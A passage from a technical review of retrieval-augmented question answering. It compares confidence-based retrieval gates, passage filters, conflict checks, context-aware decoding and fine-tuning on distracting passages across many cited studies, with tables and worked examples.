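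The argument applies to the final score, but changing the token scores before averaging them can alter the order. Wang and colleagues convert each gap to exp(−gap ÷ 3) before averaging, so their gate is not generally equivalent to one that uses the average gap directly, although they state that it is. For example, a draft with token gaps of 0 and 6 has a higher average gap than a draft with gaps of 2 and 2, so it looks more confident. After conversion, the first draft's uncertainty is 0.57 and the second's is 0.51, so the order reverses.

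Reordering the confidence scores doesn't necessarily improve them. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, applied three temperatures to the token probabilities in thirteen combinations of model and data. A temperature of 0.5 never raised the AUROC, while a temperature of 2 raised it in five combinations and a temperature of 5 in four.

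Calibration matters when an operator sets the threshold in advance as a probability. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested a threshold of 0.7 on three large models answering questions that require several facts. If confidence was below 0.7, the system added more evidence, up to three times, and declined to answer if confidence was still too low. Recalibration made the answers the system gave more accurate in all six tests. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on HotpotQA but fell by 3 to 17 on MuSiQue, a harder set.

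The most extreme case was Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue. Before recalibration, it answered nearly every question and got 15.9% right. Afterwards, it answered only 7.3% of them and got 45.5% of those right, which is 3.3% of all questions. Always reading all the evidence would have given 54.9%, but retrieval was unusually good because the evidence included passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer.

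### What a gate has to predict

Confidence in the closed-book answer estimates whether that answer is right, but a gate has to predict whether retrieval will improve it. Retrieval makes no difference to correctness if the passages don't help the model fix a wrong answer, or if the model keeps a correct answer after reading them.

Dong and colleagues compare a gate with a system that retrieves for the same number of questions, chosen at random. Count a question as +1 if retrieval rescues the answer, −1 if retrieval spoils it, and 0 otherwise. The gate's advantage in accuracy is then

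covariance of (1 if the gate retrieves, 0 if not) and (+1, 0 or −1).

In the invented outcome table, retrieval corrected 120 of 1,000 answers and spoiled 100. Retrieving for a random half of the questions would correct about 60 answers and spoil about 50, a net gain of about 10. If a gate instead chose a half containing 90 of the corrections and 30 of the spoiled answers, the net gain would be 60. That is about 50 more correct answers than random retrieval, or 5 percentage points of accuracy.

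When the researchers added a first passage, low confidence distinguished wrong answers that the passage corrected from correct answers that it spoiled, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. Earlier, GPT-5.4's uncertainty barely predicted whether meaningless text would help or hurt, but real passages can supply facts that a wrong answer lacked. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58. Confidence can therefore help decide whether to retrieve, but it is little help in deciding how many passages to use.

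### Gains at the same passage budget

Researchers often compare a gate with a system that always reads five or more passages. This can make the gate look more useful than it is, because reading fewer passages for every question might work just as well. Dong and colleagues instead capped the average number of passages and compared the gate with the best simple policy under the same cap. A simple policy either gives every question the same number of passages or picks randomly between two numbers for each question.

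They used the per-question pools and the Wikipedia index described earlier. The table shows the gate's gain over the best simple policy, in points of accuracy. The third column of figures compares the two at equal average response time, and the last shows how much a perfect policy could gain.

| | Half a passage per question | Two passages | Two passages, equal time | Perfect policy, two passages |
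|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, pool | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, pool | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MS MARCO, pool | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 | +14.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA, Wikipedia | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +10.5 |
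| Qwen3-32B, Natural Questions, Wikipedia | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 | +14.3 |

With an average of half a passage per question, some questions get no passage. The gate gained 1.0 to 7.5 points by giving passages to the questions the model was least confident about. It gained even with pools, where passages seldom spoil an answer, because passages were useful and there were too few for every question.

When the system can retrieve an average of one passage or more per question, it can retrieve for every question, so being selective helps mainly by avoiding harm. In that range, substantial gains appeared only with Wikipedia passages. The 8B model's gain of 5.1 points on TriviaQA is the most convincing, since it was about the same under exact matching and F1. The 32B model's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6 under exact matching and 0.4 under F1, so it depended on lenient scoring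 of longer answers.

### How close the gate comes to a perfect one

Qwen3-8B answered 54.1% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without retrieval, and adding five Wikipedia passages corrected its answers to another 14.7%. A gate that always chose correctly between zero and five passages would therefore reach 68.8%, compared with about 60% for the real gate. The researchers calculate that such a perfect gate would gain 14.1 points over the best simple policy, and that one that could also choose a single passage would gain 16.6. The real gate gained 5.1 points, about 30% of that 16.6-point gain.

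Confidence scores cannot close all of the remaining gap. A perfect gate uses the outcome of every run to decide when to retrieve, so it also benefits from answers that change by chance, which no confidence score could predict.

The rescue and harm rates also show when a gate has little to offer. A perfect gate beats never retrieving by the rescue rate and always retrieving by the harm rate, so its advantage over the better of the two is the

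smaller of the rescue rate and the harm rate.

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this is 13.2 points with Wikipedia passages and 3.7 with the pool. Rationing retrieval can still gain more than this when the system can't retrieve for every question.

### The cost of the first answer

A gate has to produce a closed-book answer to every question, including those it then sends to retrieval. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that answer took about 107 milliseconds, compared with 201 for retrieving five Wikipedia passages and answering from them. The closed-book pass still takes more than half as long because most of the time goes into generating the answer rather than reading the prompt.

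If the skipped questions would have taken about as long as the others, a gate saves time only when

share of questions it skips > time for the closed-book answer ÷ time to retrieve and answer.

Here that is 107 ÷ 201, or 53%. The gate on TriviaQA with Wikipedia skipped 61%, and its advantage fell only from 5.1 to 4.4 points at equal response time. With the TriviaQA pool it skipped 19%, and a simple policy did better in the same time. The gains survived in only three of the seven settings, all with Wikipedia passages. (These times are for answering one question at a time. Serving several together, or reusing part of the first run, could make the closed-book pass cheaper.)

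Large models have the same problem. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested a gate that uses a model's stated confidence to decide when to retrieve, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answering 3,000 questions. The average F1 was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with retrieval every time and 0.483 with the gate. Retrieving for the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 0.459, and choosing perfectly when to retrieve would have given 0.523. The gate used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28% more tokens, because of the extra answer.

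The improvement of 0.016 over always retrieving is not strong evidence that the gate chose well. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 retrieved for every question under the gate and still scored 0.015 higher than when it always retrieved, so the gate's choices can't have caused that difference. The comparison with random selection is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers assembled the random-selection result from the earlier runs, without running the gate's extra step.

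### Specialist medical questions

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, examined whether a gate that works on standard medical questions also works on specialist ones. They tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 multiple-choice questions each from MedQA (US medical licensing exam questions), the health and biology part of MMLU-Pro, and MedXpertQA (specialist questions with ten options). For each question, the search returned five of 10,000 documents from MedQA's training data. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

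| Qwen2.5-32B | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no retrieval | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy, always retrieving | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| Answers rescued | 23 | 11 | 66 |
| Answers spoiled | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Confidence was informative on the two sets where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, where retrieval added 11.2 points, it was no better than guessing. (The counts of rescued and spoiled answers do not quite match the accuracies. On MedXpertQA they imply a gain of 10.6 points.)

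The researchers tried five confidence scores on 200 of the specialist questions. The probability of the top option, the gap, the entropy of the options and the model's stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.39, and agreement among five samples had one of 0.522. The paper reports different AUROCs for the gap on MedXpertQA, with 0.506 in one table, 0.391 in the 200-question test and 0.45 in a third table. None of the scores looks useful for deciding when to retrieve. The values below 0.5 don't establish that high confidence was a sign of error, though, because with so few correct answers the margin of error is roughly 0.07 either way on 500 questions and 0.11 on 200.

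They also tried to fix the score by reversing it, stretching its ranks, weighting questions by their similarity to MedQA, and combining these methods. The best AUROC was 0.507. Reversing and stretching had almost no chance of working, because reversing turns an AUROC of 0.506 into 0.494 and stretching preserves the order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. When the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight, the best option on MedXpertQA was to retrieve for every question.

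Lucky guesses probably explain part of the failure. Random guessing among ten options would get 10% right, and the model got 14.8%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew only about 5%, and nearly two-thirds of its correct answers were luck. Even a confidence score that perfectly identified the known answers would then have an AUROC of only about 0.68, because it couldn't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The actual AUROC of 0.506 is well below that.

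Luck is a less convincing explanation for the five larger models that She and colleagues tested, which had 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. These got 31% to 58% of the specialist questions right, but the AUROC of their stated confidence on those questions was only 0.408 to 0.614. On MedQA, three of the models had AUROCs above 0.8. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were again near 0.5, although DeepSeek made only 8 errors in 200 questions, too few for a reliable estimate.

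She and colleagues recommend always retrieving when nobody has tested the confidence score on the target questions. On MedXpertQA, retrieval spoiled only 13 of 500 answers, so even a perfect gate would beat always retrieving by just 2.6 points. The danger is that an operator tunes a gate on standard questions and then uses it on specialist ones, where it would skip retrieval for many questions that the model could answer correctly only with retrieved text.

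### Results for smaller models

Xie and colleagues tested a gate with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, using the model's yes-or-no confidence to decide when to retrieve from the dataset's own evidence documents. Retrieving for 25% of questions raised accuracy by 9.09 points, and always retrieving raised it by 17.77. They don't compare the gate with random selection, but retrieving for a random 25% of questions would have raised accuracy by about 4.4 points, about half the gate's gain. The gate also keeps the closed-book answer after retrieval if the model is less confident in the new one.

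Before fine-tuning, confidence values clustered near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 31%. Fine-tuning spread the values out, and the tuned model gained 18.75 points when it retrieved for 58% of questions, compared with 19.75 when it always retrieved. Fine-tuning also improved the order of the scores, raising AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908, so it did more than recalibrate them.

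Models below 3 billion parameters may need a different confidence score. Mudgal (2026) found in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the entropy of individual tokens was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether the answers were right or wrong. Measuring entropy across the meanings of five sampled answers was more informative. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of zero, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C.

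Those two measurements are hard to reconcile, because a model that gives "D" a probability near 1 should produce "D" in nearly every sample unless the prompt or settings differ. The claim that token probabilities are useless at this size therefore needs checking, especially since Lee and colleagues found that these probabilities worked moderately well in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Mudgal's system sent uncertain questions to a larger model instead of retrieving text. With SmolLM2-360M as the small model and Phi-3.5-mini as the larger one, accuracy rose by an average of 26 points. But the tests didn't compare the system with using the larger model every time, so it's unclear how much the uncertainty score contributed. The tests also had only 20 to 50 questions each. Gemma3-1B gave the same wrong answers consistently, so the score could not flag them as uncertain. Sampling five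 answers also made the system use more tokens than the small model alone in every test.

### When the model knows too little

Lee and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,860 questions that another model had written from scientific and encyclopedic documents. The search covered the same documents, so it usually found the answer. The models answered 73% to 85% of the questions correctly with retrieval and 6% to 8% without it. Each model answered only 5 to 14 questions correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, so even a perfect method for deciding when to retrieve could improve accuracy by at most half a percentage point over always retrieving.

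Their more elaborate gate compared the rank of the model's confidence with the rank of a score for the retrieved answer and chose whichever was higher. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did much worse than always retrieving, at 68.4% against 80.6% on the scientific questions and 74.6% against 81.4% on the encyclopedic ones. (These figures cover every question. The system could also decline to answer, but even on the 81% of scientific questions it answered, it got only 72.5% right.) The confidence score had some value, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 across the models, but a high rank only means that an answer is more likely to be right than the model's other closed-book answers. Among the most confident 3% of Llama's closed-book answers, 42% were right, while retrieval got 81% of the same questions right. A threshold tuned for accuracy would have led the system to retrieve every time.

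### When a gate is worth having

A gate can help most when the model knows many answers, retrieval makes it lose a large share of them, and retrieval still rescues enough others to be worthwhile. With ordinary passages, Pandey's 7B model had a harm rate of 9.5% and a rescue rate of 6.5%, so a perfect gate would gain 6.5 points over never retrieving. If a real gate captured the same share of the possible gain as Dong and colleagues' 8B model did on TriviaQA, it would gain about 2 points. For Pandey's 1.5B model, which knew half as many answers, the maximum gain is 4.2 points, and a real gate would gain about 1.5 points by the same estimate.

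An operator can check these conditions by running the model with and without passages on a sample of the questions it will face. The results should show how many wrong answers retrieval corrects, how many correct answers it makes wrong, and whether low confidence separates the two groups. A few hundred questions may not be enough to choose the best policy. Dong and colleagues tried to find the fastest policy within one point of the best fixed policy using 400 questions. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the chosen policy missed that target in 56% of repeated samples, and a stricter rule reduced this to 10%.

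If the confidence score turns out to be useless, the same sample also shows whether to always retrieve or never retrieve. Always retrieving is the better default on MedXpertQA, where it added 11.2 points, but never retrieving is better for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, where five Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

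## Filtering passages, checking for conflict and training the model

A confidence gate acts before any passages are retrieved, while other methods later discard unhelpful passages, compare finished answers, adjust token probabilities as the model writes, or change the model's parameters. The methods that reduce harm from retrieval usually also lose some of the answers it would have corrected.

### Filtering out unhelpful passages

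Caldas and de Souza (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a rough idea of how much accuracy a filter could recover. They asked 13 models 300 questions and varied the share of supplied passages that lacked the answer. As that share rose from 0% to 80%, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 60.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 95.8% to 74.2% for Nous Hermes 2, a 7B model. A perfect filter might not recover all the lost accuracy, because prompts were limited to 1,500 tokens and unhelpful passages took space from helpful ones.

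Rerankers are of limited use as filters because, as described earlier, they also move distracting passages towards the top. A stricter filter checks whether a passage supports a particular answer. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, built one from a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, a small classifier that predicts whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

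1. The main model answers the question twice, with and without the passage.
2. The classifier checks whether the passage supports the question and answer taken together.
3. If it does, the system returns the answer written with the passage. Otherwise it returns the closed-book answer.

One question was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B answered correctly without retrieval, but the search returned a passage about an actor named Jason who plays someone else. That passage doesn't support any answer to the question, so the filter should reject it and restore the closed-book answer.

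Adding a random passage lowered Llama-2-13B's score by more than 10 points on average over five datasets, and the filter prevented this. It also prevented the losses that ordinary search results caused on two of the datasets. On the datasets where retrieval helped, however, the filter reduced the gain. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases per dataset in which the classifier rated the passage as weak support, although it had led to a correct answer. In about half, the classifier was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the passage did not establish the answer by itself, and the model had probably combined it with information learned in training.

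This filter is weakest against misleading passages. A passage stating that someone else plays Jason supports the wrong answer, so the filter keeps it. Ordinary distracting passages may also sometimes seem to support a wrong answer. When Llama-2-13B gave up a correct answer on Natural Questions after a low-ranked search result was added, its new answer appeared in that passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages.

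Asking the main model whether the passages are good enough takes fewer resources. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) tested this by telling five 7B models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, when none of the five passages contained the answer, the models gave this reply between 3% (Llama 2) and 52% (Gemma) of the time. But Gemma also replied "unanswerable" to 29% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer.

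### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Newer small models recognise missing evidence much better, but this does not protect them from false evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, introduced GRAB-RAG, a benchmark that tests models on the same questions with good and bad passages. It has 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Setiawan ran it on 4-bit versions of Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had five passages, in one of four conditions.

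- *Supportive*: all five are gold passages, with repeats because each question has only one or two.
- *Degraded*: three are gold, and two are high-ranked search results without the answer.
- *Missing*: all five are high-ranked search results without the answer.
- *Misleading*: one is a gold passage edited to support a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

For example, a passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer of a song was edited to name Anne Archer instead. A program could make a clean edit for 532 of the 1,000 questions. The models should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two.

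Setiawan compared five policies. The *baseline* prompt tells the model to answer using only the passages. The *abstention* prompt also tells it to decline if the passages do not contain enough information, and the *reasoning* prompt has it think through whether they do before deciding. The other two policies use the abstention prompt and add a closed-book run. The *comparison* check declines if the closed-book answer differs from the answer given with the passages, and the *language-inference* check declines if any passage contradicts the closed-book answer. Both policies skip the check if the model declined or stated a confidence below 50% in the closed-book run.

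| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers dropped, supportive | Correct answers dropped, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstention | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Language inference | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

(The last two columns cover the questions that each model answered correctly with supportive passages and the abstention prompt, so the 0% is true by definition.)

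With the abstention prompt, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 14% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74% for Llama on Natural Questions. Having the models reason first made little difference. Setiawan's explanation is that these prompts have the models check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and a misleading passage meets that test. The models were also following instructions, since every prompt limited them to the passages.

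Setiawan's results differ sharply from Park and Lee's results for missing evidence. Setiawan's models are newer, and the required output format made them write "answer" or "abstain" before anything else. Either difference may have helped, but nobody has separated their effects.

The paper gives two figures for how often an answer repeated the planted error, 63% and 59.6%. Both are right, but they cover different sets of answers. The 63% is for the 582 answers that the models gave to misleading prompts under the abstention policy, and the published breakdown implies that about 365 of these named the planted entity. The 59.6% is for all 2,350 answers from the five policies. Only 4.3% of the 2,350 were correct, and most of the answers that didn't repeat the planted error were wrong in some other way.

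GRAB-RAG counts every answer to a misleading prompt as a failure, even a correct one. It therefore doesn't directly measure how many correct answers the models lost, but its counts imply a minimum. Without retrieved text, the models correctly answered 12.0% of the questions that had a misleading version. With the misleading passages and the baseline prompt, they gave about 37 correct answers in 1,596 runs, or 2.3%. So they lost at least four-fifths of their correct answers, either to wrong answers or to refusals.

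### Why conflict checks discard good answers

The comparison check reduced answers to misleading prompts to 13.3%, but it also made the models decline half of the questions they could answer correctly with supportive passages. This happened because the closed-book answer and the answer with passages differ both when passages correct a wrong answer and when they make a correct answer wrong.

In the invented outcome table at the start, adding passages made 100 correct answers wrong and 120 wrong answers correct. A system that declined to answer whenever its answers with and without passages disagreed would avoid the 100 errors but lose the 120 corrections, and accuracy would fall from 42% to 30%. Returning the closed-book answer at every disagreement wouldn't help either, because the results would be the same as never retrieving. To do better, a system needs some evidence about which answer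 is right.

Setiawan's checks use the model's closed-book confidence, which was almost uninformative. The models stated an average confidence of 91.4% when they answered closed-book, so a cutoff of 50% excluded almost nothing. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 0% and 80% changed the results by no more than 0.3 points. The checks also have nothing to compare when a model declines to answer closed-book, as Phi did on 95% of the HotpotQA questions. On that dataset, the checks reduced the share of misleading prompts Phi answered only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

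The language-inference check dropped fewer correct answers than the comparison check when the passages were supportive, probably because it doesn't require the two answers to use similar words. It fails if the closed-book answer and the misleading passage contain the same error, because the passage then doesn't contradict the answer. Setiawan attributes the result on Natural Questions to this problem. None of the answers Llama gave to misleading prompts there under this check was correct. But there were only about 15 such answers, and a shared error would get past the comparison check as well.

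To find out why the language-inference check drops correct answers, Setiawan gave it the true answer in place of Llama's closed-book one. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers dropped with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while answers to misleading prompts stayed about the same (7.4% and 6.9%). Errors in Llama's closed-book answers therefore caused nearly all of the losses with supportive passages. With degraded passages, the check still dropped 58.3% of correct answers, down from 63.9%. Setiawan suspects that the classifier labels related passages that lack the answer as contradictions. Because the system declines to answer after a single contradiction, each extra passage adds another chance of declining wrongly.

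The confidence results are harder to interpret. In the misleading condition, the expected calibration error was 0.84 for the baseline, 0.74 for the abstention prompt and about 0.95 for both checks. The 0.95 mostly reflects how the study computed the score. Abstaining counts as correct in this condition, but the checks set confidence to zero when they detect a conflict. The lowest of the ten confidence groups has a midpoint of 0.05, so a system that correctly declined every time at zero confidence would have an error of 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. The same convention makes the comparison check look better calibrated with supportive passages, where its error was only 0.14, because it declined two-thirds of those questions and a wrong refusal at zero confidence counts as well calibrated.

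Setiawan also measured how well confidence ranked the outputs by averaging the error rate as outputs are accepted from most to least confident. Lower is better, and all five policies scored between 0.430 and 0.452. The checks changed how often the models answered but did not give users a better way to pick out the reliable answers.

### Adjusting the probabilities while the model writes

Instead of comparing finished answers, a system can run the model with and without the passage at every token and combine the two sets of scores. The best-known version is *context-aware decoding*, from Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*. It computes

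adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the passage − α × score without it,

where α sets how far to exaggerate the passage's effect. At α = 0 the model reads the passage normally, and at α = 1 the passage's influence doubles.

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 closed-book and a wrong one 0.2, and a passage changes these to 0.4 and 0.5. With log-probabilities as the scores, setting α = 1 in the formula amounts to squaring each answer's probability with the passage and dividing by its probability without it. Setting α = −0.5 averages the answer's log-probabilities with and without the passage.

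| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.7 | 0.2 | 22% |
| With the passage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Influence doubled | 0.4² ÷ 0.7 = 0.23 | 0.5² ÷ 0.2 = 1.25 | 85% |
| Log-probabilities averaged | √(0.7 × 0.4) = 0.53 | √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 | 37% |

Doubling the passage's influence makes the wrong answer clearly the most likely, while averaging keeps the right one. If the model was instead wrong closed-book and the passage corrects it, doubling strengthens the correction and averaging undoes it, because the arithmetic is the same whichever answer is true.

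Shi and colleagues wanted models to follow the passage, and they reported that the method works especially well when the passage contradicts what a model learned in training. For someone trying to preserve correct closed-book answers, that is the wrong direction. It may not help much with good passages either. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, tested it on five models of 11 to 70 billion parameters and three datasets, with gold passages for two of the datasets. It scored below ordinary reading of the passage in all 15 combinations. (Some of the drops are suspiciously large, and two different models have exactly the same score of 24.51% on TriviaQA.)

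Zhao and colleagues start from the closed-book scores instead. They add α times the difference between the scores with a relevant passage and those with an irrelevant one, and recalculate α for each token. If the model's top probability is higher closed-book than with the relevant passage, α is 1 minus the closed-book value. Otherwise, α is the top probability with the relevant passage. In the example, the top probability is 0.7 closed-book and 0.5 with the relevant passage, so α is 0.3. If the irrelevant passage doesn't change the scores, the right answer keeps 69% of the probability that the two answers share. With this method, Llama-2-70B scored 81.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 79.7% closed-book and 76.1% when it read the gold passage normally. They report that the method works best in larger models.

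### Switching between two sets of probabilities

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) describes two other adaptive versions. AdaCAD adjusts α according to how much the passage changes the probabilities, and CoCoA also uses the model's confidence. Both still blend the two sets of scores at every token, so neither can guarantee that the model will keep a correct closed-book answer.

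Their own method usually uses either the closed-book scores or the scores with the passage, and ignores the other set. It uses the closed-book scores for a token if the passage changed the probabilities only moderately, by at most 0.3 on a measure called *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, and the top closed-book token leads the next by at least 0.3. Otherwise it uses the scores with the passage, or falls back on CoCoA if those leave the top two tokens nearly tied.

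In the two-answer example, the passage changes the probabilities only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.05, and the closed-book lead is 0.5, so the method keeps the right answer. If a more persuasive passage gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.96 and the right one 0.02, the divergence would rise to about 0.35 and the method would choose the passage's answer. The "no worse" in the method's name therefore applies only when the passage has a limited effect, which excludes the passages that mislead the model most.

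The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this. On 100 questions with hard distracting passages, the model scored 50% closed-book and 29% with the passage, so it lost at least 42% of its correct answers. The new method raised the score to 31%, recovering 2 of the 21 points lost. On questions where passages helped, it scored slightly lower than ordinary reading, 62% against 64%.

Tao and Agrawal report much larger gains, such as 32 points over CoCoA alone on their controlled questions with the same model. Those gains are over another decoding method, which may do worse than ordinary reading. Most of the controlled questions also test how passages affect answers the model had given with high confidence, and the researchers tuned the thresholds on those same questions. The gain over CoCoA averaged 5.7 points across the full benchmarks. CoCoA handled only 1% to 2% of tokens in the tests, so the benefit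 comes almost entirely from choosing between the two sets of scores.

### Seven methods on the same passages

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on up to eleven models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. The methods included better prompts, fine-tuning, two adaptive forms of decoding, and a procedure in which the model checks whether a passage is relevant and then whether its answer is faithful to the passage. The other two switch off attention heads that carry information either from the passage or from memory.

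The benchmark uses gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages. With a gold or conflicting passage, a model succeeds if it gives the answer the passage supports. With an irrelevant one, it succeeds if it repeats its closed-book answer, right or wrong. A model can therefore succeed on conflicting passages by adopting a false statement, so a high score there does not necessarily show that it keeps its correct answers.

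None of the methods did well with both relevant and irrelevant passages. On Natural Questions and on DRUID, a set of real claims with evidence from the web, the average gain across all passage types was close to zero. One decoding method gives the passage less weight when the model seems unsure of it. This helped with irrelevant passages and hurt with conflicting ones, while switching off the memory heads did the reverse.

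Of the methods here, the relevance check is the closest to a filter for small models. With it, Qwen2.5-7B kept its closed-book answer on 73% of the Natural Questions items with irrelevant passages, the highest score for any combination of model and method. It followed relevant passages 59% of the time. The fine-tuned 32B version kept its closed-book answer on 46% of the items with irrelevant passages and followed relevant passages 74% of the time. The irrelevant passages came from the same Wikipedia page as the gold ones, so they were quite hard to dismiss.

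Simple tests can also overstate how well these methods work. In the benchmark, models followed one-sentence false statements almost perfectly with prompting, fine-tuning or memory suppression, but the same methods brought no comparable improvement on the longer passages in the other two datasets.

### Training on distracting passages

Training can teach a model to ignore unhelpful passages without a second run or a separate classifier. In *Beyond Relevance*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. In the "ordinary" version, the passages were the top search results. In the "distracting" version, half the questions had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones the researchers could find or generate, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant ones. The table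 shows accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, averaged over four test sets.

| | 3B, no relevant passage | 3B, relevant passage | 8B, no relevant passage | 8B, relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.2% | 51.4% | 12.8% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary passages | 13.3% | 57.1% | 21.0% | 62.4% |
| Distracting passages | 21.4% | 55.6% | 32.0% | 59.8% |

Training on distracting passages helped most when no passage was relevant and the model had to rely on memory. When a relevant passage was there, the model scored 1.5 to 2.6 points lower than after ordinary training. On TriviaQA, which supplied no training questions, accuracy without a relevant passage rose from 39.8% to 68.9% for the 8B model and from 38.0% to 54.1% for the 3B model. With a relevant passage, both models did about as well on TriviaQA as they had after ordinary training, or better.

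These are among the largest improvements any method has achieved in small models. The published gain of "up to 7.5%" is in overall accuracy compared with ordinary training, and the effect is larger on questions without a relevant passage. In the averaged results, the largest overall gain over training on the top search results is 6.9 points, for the 3B model on TriviaQA.

The study has no closed-book scores, so it's unclear how many of the recovered answers the models could have given without passages before training. Some of the improvement may come from answering questions that the untrained model would have declined. A model trained to answer without supporting passages may also guess more often when it hasn't learned the answer, and accuracy alone doesn't show this.

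Yoran and colleagues tried a milder version of this earlier. They trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions, pairing each with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. When given random passages, the trained model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval. Averaged over three datasets, training on this mix beat training on top results alone by 3.2 points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.2 points when they were top results.

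A related method, RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), mixes the relevant document with distracting ones in its training examples and leaves it out of some of them. If the training passages always contained the answer, the model would not be trained to answer from memory.

### Whether learning to follow passages makes a model easier to mislead

Some researchers train models for the opposite purpose, to stop them from repeating outdated or mistaken knowledge when a passage is right. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this by weakening the memory of Llama-3-8B. Each layer of the model contains an attention part and a *feed-forward network*, which researchers regard as the main store of learned facts. Certain feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers were more active when the model's answer contradicted an accurate passage. Huang and colleagues set the output of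 eight of these networks to zero and then fine-tuned the model.

Part of the fine-tuning minimises the penalty

max(0, γ − log P(correct answer with the passage) + log P(correct answer without it)).

This rewards the model for making the correct answer more probable with the passage than without it, by a margin γ. The model can meet that goal by getting worse at recalling the answer. If γ is 1 and the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 with the passage and 0.4 without it, the penalty is 0.31. Raising 0.8 to 1 would still leave a penalty of 0.08, but lowering 0.4 to 0.29 would remove it. In the real model, the correct answer did become far less probable without the passage.

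The main test used only questions where the model's closed-book answer contradicted an accurate passage, so it didn't measure how often passages made the model give up a correct answer. On average over six datasets, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from fine-tuning, since the same training without suppression reached 69.47%. Suppression mainly reduced how often the model repeated its old answer, from 7.0% to 6.2%.

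Another test, ConFiQA, gives the model passages that contradict real facts and counts an answer as a success if it follows the passages. The table shows the results on its simplest question set.

| Llama-3-8B | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Prompt that attributes the passage to a speaker and asks for the speaker's view | 66.2% | 13.7% |
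| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 5.0% |
| ParamMute | 81.2% | 3.7% |

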